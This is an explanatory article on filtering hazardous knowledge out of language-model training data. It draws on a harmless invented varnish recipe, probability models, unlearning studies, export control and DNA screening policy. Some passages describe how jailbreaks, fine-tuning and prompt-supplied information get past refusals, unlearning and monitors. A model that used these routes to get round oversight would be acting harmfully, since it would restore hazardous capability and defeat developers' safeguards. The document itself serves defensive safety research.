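# Choosing which link of a hazardous knowledge chain to remove from training data

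## What is a hazardous knowledge chain, and why remove only one link?

A hazardous knowledge chain is a set of pieces of knowledge, called links, that together enable a dangerous task and are each necessary for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, absorb much of what people have written down, including material that could help someone make a weapon. A developer can keep such material out of a model by filtering, which means removing text from the training data before training. The best-known filtering experiments have targeted whole topics. But if a dangerous task needs every link of its chain, removing one link should be enough, and the developer then has to choose which one.

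### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product, without anyone entering them. If it reliably completes "the capital of Peru is", the answer must be stored somewhere in its parameters.

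A model's dependence on its training text is easiest to see when researchers invent the facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and a few other attributes. Anything such a model can answer about these people came from the biographies. A model also doesn't need a whole document on a subject to learn about it. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early model, picked up basic French from snippets scattered through English pages.

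Filtering happens before the model learns any of this. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text) to score every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Other developers filter too, but they publish little about how. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

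Training a model to refuse is different from filtering its training data, and it happens later. After pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of good behaviour, including declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but does not remove its knowledge, and users who find the right wording, a "jailbreak", can often get past the refusal. EleutherAI, the research group behind one of the main filtering studies, explains the intuition for filtering in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which says that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it has no knowledge of.

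Developers commonly combine data filtering with safety-focused post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the two as separate parts of one safety programme, but the filtering it describes deals mainly with sexual content and personal data. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

Another method, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge that a model has already acquired. It takes much less compute than training again from scratch, but so far it has proved fragile. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) say in *DETER* that an attacker can rapidly undo unlearning done after pretraining, and they find filtering more resistant.

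### Monitored models and open-weight models

How much this matters depends on who controls the model after release. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model over the internet, the developer can run a monitor, a system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and flags dangerous ones. The developer can also block accounts or update the model later.

In the other setting, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without the developer seeing what they do. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* adds that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that many governments have expressed concern about the lack of safeguards.

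Open weights weaken every safeguard that leaves the knowledge in place, because a user can fine-tune the model (continue its training on a small dataset of their choosing) to remove its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger post-training safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content quickly made it ineffective. Their models trained on filtered data stayed ignorant after the same fine-tuning because they had never learned the hazardous knowledge.

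However, filtering also has a gap, because a user can obtain the missing link elsewhere and put it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the missing information in the prompt, the models used it well. The user has to get the link past a monitor if the developer serves the model, but not if the model is open-weight.

### A harmless chain to reason with

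Real hazardous chains are poorly suited to open discussion, so suppose an amateur violin maker wants a model's help to reproduce a lost varnish. The recipe and its difficulties are invented. The chain has four links, and the varnish fails if any one is missing.

Link W is the resin's source, which only one web page names. Link X is the temperature at which the mixture has to cook. Somebody once measured it, but chemical theory does not predict it. Link Y is a technique for applying the varnish, which violin makers show to apprentices and have hardly ever written down. Link Z is an additive whose name appears in no other context.

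Each link is the natural pick under a different rule:

- Remove the rarest link (W), because a filter has few copies to catch.
- Remove the link that is hardest to infer (X), because the model cannot work it out from everything else it has learned.
- Remove the link that is hardest to find in public (Y), because the user cannot fill the gap with a search engine.
- Remove the link that is easiest to notice when a user supplies it (Z), because a monitor can then catch the user who brings it back.

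W and Y are both scarce in writing, but they differ in how easily someone can learn them without the model. Anyone who types the right words may find the page that names the resin in one search, however rare it is in the training data. Learning a technique that is passed on in workshops requires an apprenticeship or a violin maker willing to teach it.

All four rules aim to reduce the recovery chance, which is the probability that a user working with the filtered model ends up with the removed link anyway. The model can learn the link from missed copies (statements of it that the filter failed to catch), the model can infer it, or the user can find it and type it in. Each rule picks the link that looks safest against one of these routes, but that link may be easy to recover by another. The fourth rule also depends on a monitor, so it is close to useless for an open-weight model.

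### One link or the whole topic

The alternative is to remove the whole topic. For the varnish, that would mean deleting everything on resins, solvents, wood finishing and instrument repair. The model would then be useless to a museum conservator or someone restoring a table, as well as to the forger of old violins. Collateral loss is the useful knowledge or ability that a filter removes along with its target, and avoiding it is the main reason to remove only one link.

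Removing hazardous biology knowledge mainly harms a model's performance in biology and related subjects, as one would expect. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) steered hazardous knowledge into separable parts of a model and then cut those parts out. When the knowledge removed was biological, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the resulting drop on a broad academic test, although they supply only 15 per cent of its questions. This method removes knowledge after training, so the result is only a rough guide to filtering training data. But Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with filters, where an overly aggressive one did its damage mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

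The loss may not always be large. Chen and colleagues found a threshold at which scores on their tests of harmless abilities did not decline significantly. O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8 per cent of their pretraining documents and report no observed degradation of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI's account of the same work mentions a slight drop in general knowledge under the strictest filter. These are mostly exam-style tests on models well below the frontier, and they might not detect the loss of what a working virologist needs.

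The second argument for removing only one link is that there is less text to find. Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling that much text accurately as the critical challenge for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge arises from only a small subset of documents. If so, a developer could examine every candidate passage about one link more carefully than would be practical for a whole field.

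A single link can still be hard to filter out. The filter has to search the entire collection, and one sentence about the resin may appear in a travel memoir that no filter for varnish chemistry would flag. Rathi and Radford warn that models which learn efficiently might pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples. A single-link filter may achieve nothing if it misses one clear statement of its link, whereas if a whole-topic filter misses one page, the model still learns almost nothing else about the topic.

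One reason to remove the whole topic is that the developer does not have to guess which link matters. Removing a single link works only if the list of links is right, the task cannot be done without that link, and the model cannot rebuild it from what remains. The last condition can easily fail. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that no longer holds the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still holds that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can infer the missing fact. The remaining facts can also be useful without proving the missing one. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model made to forget which county a New Jersey township lies in still has the name of a neighbouring town and that town's county, which is enough for a good guess.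 Removing the whole topic also removes many of these related facts.

Filtering out a single link also creates a practical problem, because someone has to write down which link it is, and anyone who reads that document learns which part of the task is hard. A list of broad topics reveals much less.

Removing the whole topic is an imperfect solution because topics have no clear boundaries. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and concedes that some dangerous capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The post describes a training method meant to ease the trade-off by confining each sensitive subject to its own module, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep for a vetted laboratory. In the experiments, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the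 subject. The method still removes knowledge by subject, however, and the researchers have not tried it on a production model.

The balance probably differs between monitored and open-weight models. If the developer of a monitored model removes the wrong link, they can tighten the monitor and choose better next time, and scientists can keep using the model. A wrong choice in an open-weight model is permanent, which is a strong reason to accept more collateral loss there.

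### What researchers have compared so far

No published study appears to have removed different links of one chain from training data and compared the results. Chen and colleagues, who filtered by topic, say it is an open question how far targeted removal is possible. Choosing a link therefore means relying on related evidence, the closest of which is about unlearning.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning using family and other relations between characters in the Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they chose 100 facts that the model could also reconstruct from other facts. For example, one can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from knowing who their parents are. They treated each route to a target fact like a chain, only as strong as the fact in it that the model held least firmly. They then compared three policies: unlearning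 only the target fact, unlearning it with every supporting fact their search had found, and unlearning it with a cut set, meaning a selection of supporting facts that blocks every route they had found. The table gives the results for one of their five unlearning methods. "Routes weakened" runs from 0 (no effect) to 1, and "neighbours kept" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

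| What Wang and colleagues removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours kept | Gemma4-31B: routes weakened | Gemma4-31B: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and a cut set | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On the first model, removing the cut set worked nearly as well as removing everything, with far less collateral loss. On the second, it preserved neighbouring facts but was considerably less effective. These results are encouraging for selective removal in general, but they give little evidence about how to choose which facts to remove, because Wang and colleagues tested only one rule, which favoured cutting facts the model held with low confidence. The facts were also harmless trivia, and they were removed after training.

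Wu and colleagues had already shown that there is usually more than one way to block a deduction. In their invented family tree, more than half the facts had between 6 and 17 different minimal sets whose removal would keep the fact from being deduced. They scored an unlearning method against whichever set it came closest to removing, so they did not examine whether one set was better to remove than another.

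*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers made models unlearn single facts, then asked questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts, such as the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. They could extract the right answer from one model for 98.1 per cent of the affected chain questions before unlearning and 90.0 per cent afterwards. But they could also still extract 66.8 per cent of the single facts the model had supposedly unlearned, so in most cases the link was still there. The result therefore counts against unlearning as a way to remove a link, but doesn't show whether a chain breaks when the link is really absent.

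Filtering is the cleaner way to find out. Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one model from scratch, each without a different link of the same harmless chain, and then measuring how often people working with each copy recover the missing link. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters to compare filters, so a well-funded research group could run this test.

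## When does removing one link stop the whole chain?

If a task needs every link of a chain, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting each link. For example, suppose a violin maker's chances of getting the four links of the varnish are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of getting all four is about 0.07. Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, and setting any of them to zero makes success impossible. The same proportional cut therefore has the same effect on any link, but a filter can lower some of these numbers much further than others.

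### How much the model adds to each link

Filtering removes only the model's help. A user with a 0.9 chance of getting an easy link without the model still has at least that chance after filtering.

Suppose the hardest link is the cooking temperature (X), which the violin maker has a 0.1 chance of getting right without help. A model that has learned the temperature might raise that chance to 0.6. Its help with one of the easy links might raise the chance of getting that easy link right from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives the probability of making the varnish in each case.

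| What the model helps with | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Neither link | 0.07 |
| The easy link only | 0.08 |
| The hardest link only | 0.44 |
| Both links | 0.48 |

If the model helps with both links, filtering out the temperature cuts the probability of success from 0.48 to 0.08, while filtering out the easy link cuts it only to 0.44. In general, a perfect filter divides the probability of success by the factor by which the model had raised that link's probability. That factor can be at most about 1.11 for a link that starts at 0.9, but it can be as high as 10 for a link that starts at 0.1.

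*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a multiplicative model to turn the results of AI capability tests into estimates of risk. In one scenario, AI raises the success rate at a technical step from about 20 to 40 per cent for the most highly trained people, and from about 1 to 11 per cent for a much larger group with less training. The larger group gains fewer percentage points, but its chances rise about elevenfold rather than doubling. The inputs are largely one researcher's judgement. Eleven reviewers gave similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty.

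Removing the hardest link is therefore a reasonable first guess, but people tend to trust this kind of guess too much. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) describes a gamble that pays out only if two independent events both happen, with chances of 20 and 40 per cent. Raising the first chance to 35 per cent or the second to 70 per cent makes the overall chance 14 per cent either way. Across nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people tended to favour improving the less likely event, even when improving the other would have helped more.

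A developer could make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose the hardest link is the application technique (Y), which takes months of practice, and the model's advice raises the violin maker's chance of mastering it from 0.1 to only 0.12. If the model also raises the chance of finding the resin (W) from 0.3 to 0.9, then filtering out information about the resin cuts the chance of success by two thirds, while filtering out information about the technique cuts it by only a sixth. The better target is the link where the model multiplies the chance of success the most, even if another link is harder.

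Estimating those proportions is difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating how often people would succeed at each required step with little or no AI. Experts then judge how much a model would help, using evidence such as benchmark scores, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the final estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to cyber and biological misuse, and found too little biological evidence to support a quantitative threshold. A developer choosing between links will probably have only rough guesses, which can distinguish a sixfold effect from a 10 per cent effect but not two effects of similar size.

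### Which users a missing link stops

Multiplying average success rates can give the wrong answer when users differ in skill. Suppose half of all users are experts who get each of two links with probability 0.9, and the other half are novices who get each with probability 0.1. The average for each link is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But experts get both links with probability 0.81 and novices with probability 0.01, so the true overall rate is 0.41.

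Anterola and colleagues avoid this error, in principle, by defining the probability of each step as the chance of passing it after passing all the earlier ones, which makes the product exact. In the example, someone who has the first link gets the second with probability 0.82, because most people who get that far are experts. Similarly, anyone able to recover the first missing link is more likely than average to recover the second, which limits what a developer gains by removing a second link as a backup.

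Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, present a simple model of biological risk centred on differences between people. An actor who intends harm has to pass N independent steps. An actor's power is roughly their resources and ability, and the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Actors whose power is well below a step's difficulty almost always fail, and those well above it almost always succeed. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and a few very strong ones.

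In this model, an attack that requires a long chain of steps is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because weak actors are more likely to fail at each step. Suppose a strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 0.5 chance, and there are twenty weak actors for every strong one. With eight steps, the strong actor succeeds 43 per cent of the time and each weak actor 0.4 per cent, so the strong actor accounts for most of the successes. With two steps, the figures are 81 and 25 per cent, and the twenty weak actors together account for about six times as many successes as the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that weak actors quickly become the more likely source of an attack as the number of necessary steps falls.

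In the model, when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. This follows from the S-shaped curve, on which someone with a fair chance at the hardest step is almost certain to pass the easier ones. The easier steps therefore multiply that person's overall chance of success by nearly one. An AI model that supplies the hardest link lets many people complete the chain who otherwise could not, and a filter that removes that link stops them again. Supplying or removing an easy link changes little.

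Sandberg and Nelson's result depends on their assumptions, including that the steps are independent, and if two obstacles were nearly equal, both would limit success. The result also applies less to strong actors. Filtering doesn't stop a well-funded laboratory that can pass the hardest step unaided, so removing a link mainly protects against people with few resources. In the varnish example, the filter would stop an amateur but hardly hinder a conservation institute.

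### Substitutes and cut sets

So far each link has had no replacement. Suppose that three other resins work as well as the one named on the single web page. The developer filters out the original resin, and the violin maker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the others. The chance of missing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, so the violin maker finds at least one about 66 per cent of the time. With ten such substitutes, the chance of finding at least one would be 97 per cent.

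Anterola and colleagues use this formula for any step with more than one possible route. They warn that giving such a step a single small probability, as though it had only one route, will understate the overall chance of success. A developer can make that mistake by judging the original resin very hard to recover without considering whether a substitute would work.

The calculation assumes that the three searches succeed or fail independently. If one reference book lists all three resins and the violin maker either finds the book or doesn't, the chance of finding at least one resin stays at 30 per cent. Correlation therefore makes a group of substitutes less useful to the person searching, whereas it makes a chain of necessary links easier to complete than multiplying the averages implies.

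In reliability engineering, a cut set is a set of components whose loss stops the system even if everything else works. According to *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014), a cut set is minimal if the system would still work after losing any smaller part of the set. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes a minimal cut set with one member as a single point of failure, which engineers try to eliminate. The developer of a training data filter hopes to find one, because removing that link alone would stop the whole chain.

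In the original varnish chain, each of the four links is a minimal cut set by itself. Once the three new resins exist, the minimal cut sets are the temperature, the application technique, the additive, and all four resins together. The link is now any suitable resin, so removing only the original one no longer stops the chain. The developer could filter out all four resins, but that would mean four searches of the training data, four chances to miss a copy, and more collateral loss. Removing one of the other links makes more sense unless they are much easier to recover.

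A cut set is guaranteed to block only the routes used to find it. *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) gives an example in which removing two connections blocks all three listed paths between two points in a network but leaves an unlisted fourth path open. Similarly, a link may appear in every known recipe only because nobody has needed to look for an alternative, and making that link scarce gives people a reason to look. A link with a known physical reason why nothing can replace it is a safer choice than one that is merely common to the known recipes.

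### Several chains that share links

Often a substitute changes more than one link, and it is clearer to treat the result as a separate chain. Say the violin maker can get the same finish from three recipes:

- The original needs the resin (W), the temperature (X), the technique (Y) and the additive (Z).
- The second uses a common resin and no additive, but needs the temperature (X) and a special polish (P).
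- The third involves no cooking and needs the technique (Y) and the same polish (P).

No link appears in all three recipes, so no single removal blocks them all. The developer has to remove a set of links that includes at least one from each recipe, called a hitting set. Five pairs work here: the temperature with the technique, or the polish with any one of the original four links. The choice between these pairs depends on how easily a user could recover each link.

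Some recipes can be left out of the calculation. If a fourth recipe needed everything in the second plus a rare pigment, any set that blocked the second would also block the fourth. In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) use the same simplification to work out which assumptions a communication protocol needs to be safe, such as a particular key remaining secret. For each possible attack, they list the assumptions that would rule it out. They then discard any attack whose list contains another attack's whole list, and look for the smallest sets of assumptions that rule out all the remaining attacks. They show that several equally minimal sets can exist.

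For a handful of recipes, an ordinary computer can find the smallest hitting set by checking every combination of links. With 20 candidate links, there are about a million combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. For a short list, making sure no recipe is missing is harder than finding the hitting set.

Mittal and Thakkar built their list with a program that proposes a set of assumptions, uses a protocol checker to look for an attack that still works, records what would have stopped that attack, and proposes a new set. For all 18 security goals they tried, the result matched an exhaustive check with the same tool. A developer could adapt this method by having human experts look for a recipe that survives each proposed removal. However, the experts' failure to find another recipe would not prove that none exists, whereas a protocol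 checker can establish that no attack remains, at least within the limits of its search.

### An adversary who re-plans

People who want to complete a dangerous task can also change their plans after the developer acts. Military planners and economists study this situation as an interdiction problem. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models a project manager who wants to finish a project as quickly as possible and an interdictor with a limited budget who wants to delay it. Each task in the project has a duration, and some tasks cannot start until others finish. Attacking a task adds a fixed delay to it. The interdictor moves first and has to anticipate that the project manager will see the attacks and make the best possible new plan.

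Delaying a task does not always delay the project. If the violin maker needs ten weeks to obtain a resin and can spend seven of those weeks learning to apply it, delaying the lessons by three weeks does not delay the violin, but delaying the resin by three weeks delays the violin by the same amount, unless the maker can pay for faster delivery or switch to another recipe.

How hard it is to find the best attack depends on what the project manager can do in response:

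- If there is only one technology (one way to carry out the project), no task can go faster, and every attack costs the same, a computer can find the best plan quickly even for a large project.
- If attacks differ in cost, the problem is hard in theory. A standard method still works well unless the budget is a very large number.
- If the project manager can spend money to speed up tasks, the problem becomes hard even when all the numbers are small. Brown and colleagues prove this by showing that the problem can encode set covering, a close relative of the hitting-set problem.
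- If the project manager can switch technologies, even evaluating one proposed attack can be hard, because that means working out the project manager's best reply.

Brown and colleagues add that real projects usually have few alternative technologies, so an analyst can solve a simpler problem for each and pick the best of the resulting plans. That shortcut can fail if the project manager can switch technologies afterwards. For example, a violin maker might have two varnish recipes that each take ten weeks, and an interdictor might be able to attack only one step. Attacking a step found in only one recipe adds five weeks to that recipe, while attacking a step that both share adds three weeks to each. An analyst who considered each recipe separately would choose a five-week delay, but the violin maker would then use the other recipe and lose no time. Attacking the shared step would delay the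 violin by three weeks with either recipe.

In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) also found a decisive shared step in a larger application, a published case study with three alternative technologies. All three required the same task, which was a weak point, or what policy analysts would call a chokepoint, at every level of effort they considered. Standard software solved the model in a few minutes on a personal computer, so the theoretical difficulty was no obstacle at that size.

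In the later paper *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (2026), the interdictor attacks a whole group of tasks with linked delays. Filtering can have a similar effect. A page that names the varnish's resin may also give the temperature, so deleting the page removes a copy of both. But if two links often appear together, a user who finds one such page elsewhere may easily recover both.

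Interdiction models are a useful guide to how an adversary adapts, but they represent delay, whereas filtering is meant to cause ignorance. In Brown and colleagues' model, every task eventually gets done. Someone who lacks a piece of knowledge may never find it, or may find it in an afternoon and then easily share it with everyone else. A physical attack on a task also affects the project manager directly, whereas filtering removes knowledge from only one AI model, and people can still learn it from libraries, teachers and other models.

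The two approaches can recommend different links. Delaying the application lessons by three weeks achieved nothing because the violin maker had three weeks to spare, but the varnish would fail if the violin maker never learned the technique. A developer who ranked links by the delay they cause might therefore dismiss one whose permanent absence would stop the task.

The assumption that the adversary sees every move may not hold either. Unlike a project manager, who knows which task has fallen behind, a user may not know which link a developer has removed. An inexperienced violin maker might accept a confident wrong answer about the temperature and learn of the gap only when the varnish fails. Not knowing which link is missing slows re-planning, but a user with an open-weight model has unlimited time to test its answers and find out.

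## What do biosecurity and export control look for in a chokepoint?

Governments were choosing which step of a dangerous process to control long before anyone filtered training data. Export control officials decide which goods to keep out of a rival's weapons programme, and biosecurity specialists decide which laboratory purchases to check. Both look for a chokepoint, a step that most routes to the goal pass through and that someone can control. The hardest step is a poor chokepoint if nobody can control it, even though it may be the step that limits most people.

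### The Wassenaar criteria

One published set of criteria comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes as an export control regime with 42 participating states. It covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The states make decisions by consensus. They agree on lists of items, and each state applies them through its own laws.

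The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains the criteria for putting a dual-use item on the list. The item has to be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing a military capability. The states should then consider four more things:

- whether countries outside the arrangement can supply the item
- whether governments can control its export effectively
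- whether they can specify the item clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it should not normally go on the list unless the extra coverage is necessary or the two regimes have different aims.

The states adopted the first version of the criteria in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement still posts the criteria on its *Control Lists* page, beside the current lists, which the states last amended in December 2025.

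Only the first requirement concerns how much the item matters to a military. The other four concern whether listing it would achieve anything. A component could be indispensable to a missile and still be a poor candidate for listing because a dozen outside countries sell it. The criteria have no weights, so the states have to negotiate what to do with an item that does well on one and badly on another.

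Each criterion has a counterpart for a developer who is choosing which link to filter out.

| Wassenaar criterion | Counterpart in filtering | In the varnish chain |
|---|---|---|
| Key element of a military capability | The task fails without the link | True of all four links |
| Foreign availability | Whether a user can get the link from the web, a book, a teacher or another model | One search may find the resin (W), but few people can teach the technique (Y) |
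| Ability to control exports | Whether a monitor can catch the link when a user supplies it | The additive's name (Z) stands out, while the temperature (X) is only a number |
| Clear and objective specification | Whether the developer can write a filter that finds the link and little else | A filter can search for the additive's name, but no search term covers every description of the technique |
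| Control by another regime | Whether another safeguard already covers the link | Shops might check who buys the additive |

Foreign availability is the export-control criterion that applies most directly to filtering training data. Export controls achieve little if the buyer can go to another country, and the same is true of a filter if the user can go to another source, such as a rival developer's model. The Wassenaar states deal with this problem by agreeing on common lists of controlled items. AI developers could in principle do the same, although a shared list of links to remove would be harder to keep secret.

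The states have struggled with specification. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, found that they had adequately settled how to classify quantum cryptography but had much more difficulty with computers and with focal plane arrays, the sensors used in thermal cameras. As computers changed, the states replaced one measure of performance with another. A filter has a different difficulty, because the varnish's cooking temperature never changes but people can write it in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or describe what the mixture looks like when it is hot enough.

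The states have also agreed on a "catch-all" for unlisted items. An exporter needs permission to send an unlisted dual-use item to a country under an arms embargo if the authorities have told the exporter that the item may have a military use. A monitor can similarly judge what a conversation seems to be for, even if the user never mentions a listed link. A filter can't make that judgment because the developer applies it before the model has any users.

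None of the selection criteria corresponds to choosing the link that is hardest to infer. The nearest idea is in a separate *Compendium* checklist for analysing arms build-ups, which includes whether the importing state could reverse-engineer what it buys. But reverse engineering starts from a sample of the item, whereas a model may be able to infer a missing link from other facts without having seen it. Export control therefore offers little guidance on choosing a link this way.

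### When another safeguard already covers a link

The last Wassenaar criterion avoids putting two safeguards on one link, for good reason. Suppose that shops check who buys the varnish additive and turn away 80 per cent of would-be forgers. The developer can filter out either the additive or the cooking temperature, and either filter would also stop 80 per cent. If the two safeguards work independently, a forger has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of getting past both, whichever link the developer chooses.

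Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some common substance works as well as the additive. If the developer has filtered out the additive, the substitute gets the forger past both the shop check and the filter, and the forger's overall chance of success rises to about 33 per cent. If the developer has filtered out the temperature instead, the substitute gets the forger past only the shop check, and the chance is about 9 per cent. When another safeguard already covers a link, the developer should usually filter out a different one, so that one substitute cannot defeat both.

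### Why biosecurity policy watches orders of synthetic DNA

Companies make synthetic DNA from sequences that customers specify, and laboratories use it every day in ordinary research. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint against deliberately engineered pandemics. IFP's researchers and their partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising.

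Biosecurity analysts give three reasons for treating synthetic DNA as a chokepoint. First, almost every engineering route needs it, whereas many other supplies matter only to a narrow class of threats. Second, the supplier can see from an order who the customer is and what they want to make, but can't tell from an order for pipettes how they will be used. Third, gene-length DNA is difficult to make well, so there are few suppliers. IFP counts roughly 200 worldwide, with about 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU.

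These reasons closely match the Wassenaar criteria: synthetic DNA is a key element, buyers have few alternative sources, and suppliers can recognise a worrying order. IFP does not argue that obtaining the DNA is the hardest part of the work. Its ranking is not neutral, because it is campaigning for mandatory screening, but its comparison with 200 alternatives is more than any AI developer has published about the links in a hazardous knowledge chain.

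The main weakness is that many suppliers do not screen. Screening costs money and mostly benefits other people, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does it. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which should reduce that advantage but not remove it. Researchers posing as customers have shown that a determined buyer can get round the present system.

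IFP also modelled how the benefit of screening grows with the share of suppliers that screen. In the model, a malicious buyer may give up, get caught or try another supplier. Raising the share from 10 to 20 per cent made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50 to 60 per cent. IFP set a target of more than 80 per cent by 2030. Screening can work without full coverage because, besides blocking orders, it may deter people from ordering and leaves records that help investigators find those who do.

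IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. The comparison overstates the benefit of DNA screening, which is almost zero at such low coverage in IFP's own model. But it explains why IFP opposes publishing a list of the suppliers that screen, since a malicious buyer could use the list to avoid them. A developer has the same reason not to disclose which link it removed.

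The result about partial coverage does not carry over to filtering. A DNA buyer has to pick a supplier and risks picking one that screens, whereas a model is trained on everything the filter leaves in. If a filter catches 80 per cent of the pages that state the cooking temperature, the model can still learn it from the remaining 20 per cent. The filter also cannot deter or report anyone. A user who asks a filtered model for the missing link gets a wrong answer or none, and nobody finds out that the user asked unless a monitor is running.

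### Screening rules in 2026

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces official guidance back to 2010. The government revised that guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding. A 2025 executive order overturned the requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

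On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement, 15 months after the deadline in that order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rules cover sales of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New synthesisers must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

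The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could revise the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has passed. In June, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in which American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for such a law.

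*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing *Science*, reports other objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies only in the United States, it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and not every route depends on synthetic DNA. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP has found at least one case of this, in which a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

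### One chokepoint or many safeguards

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends layering safeguards across many steps rather than starting with a search for the best single point. It describes two general pathways, deliberate misuse and an accident during legitimate research, and matches existing policy proposals to the stages of each. Some safeguards help with both pathways and others with only one. Screening orders for malicious customers, for instance, does little about an accident in a laboratory that obtained its materials legitimately.

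*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers even more ground. It treats DNA screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it, responding to it and making society more resilient.

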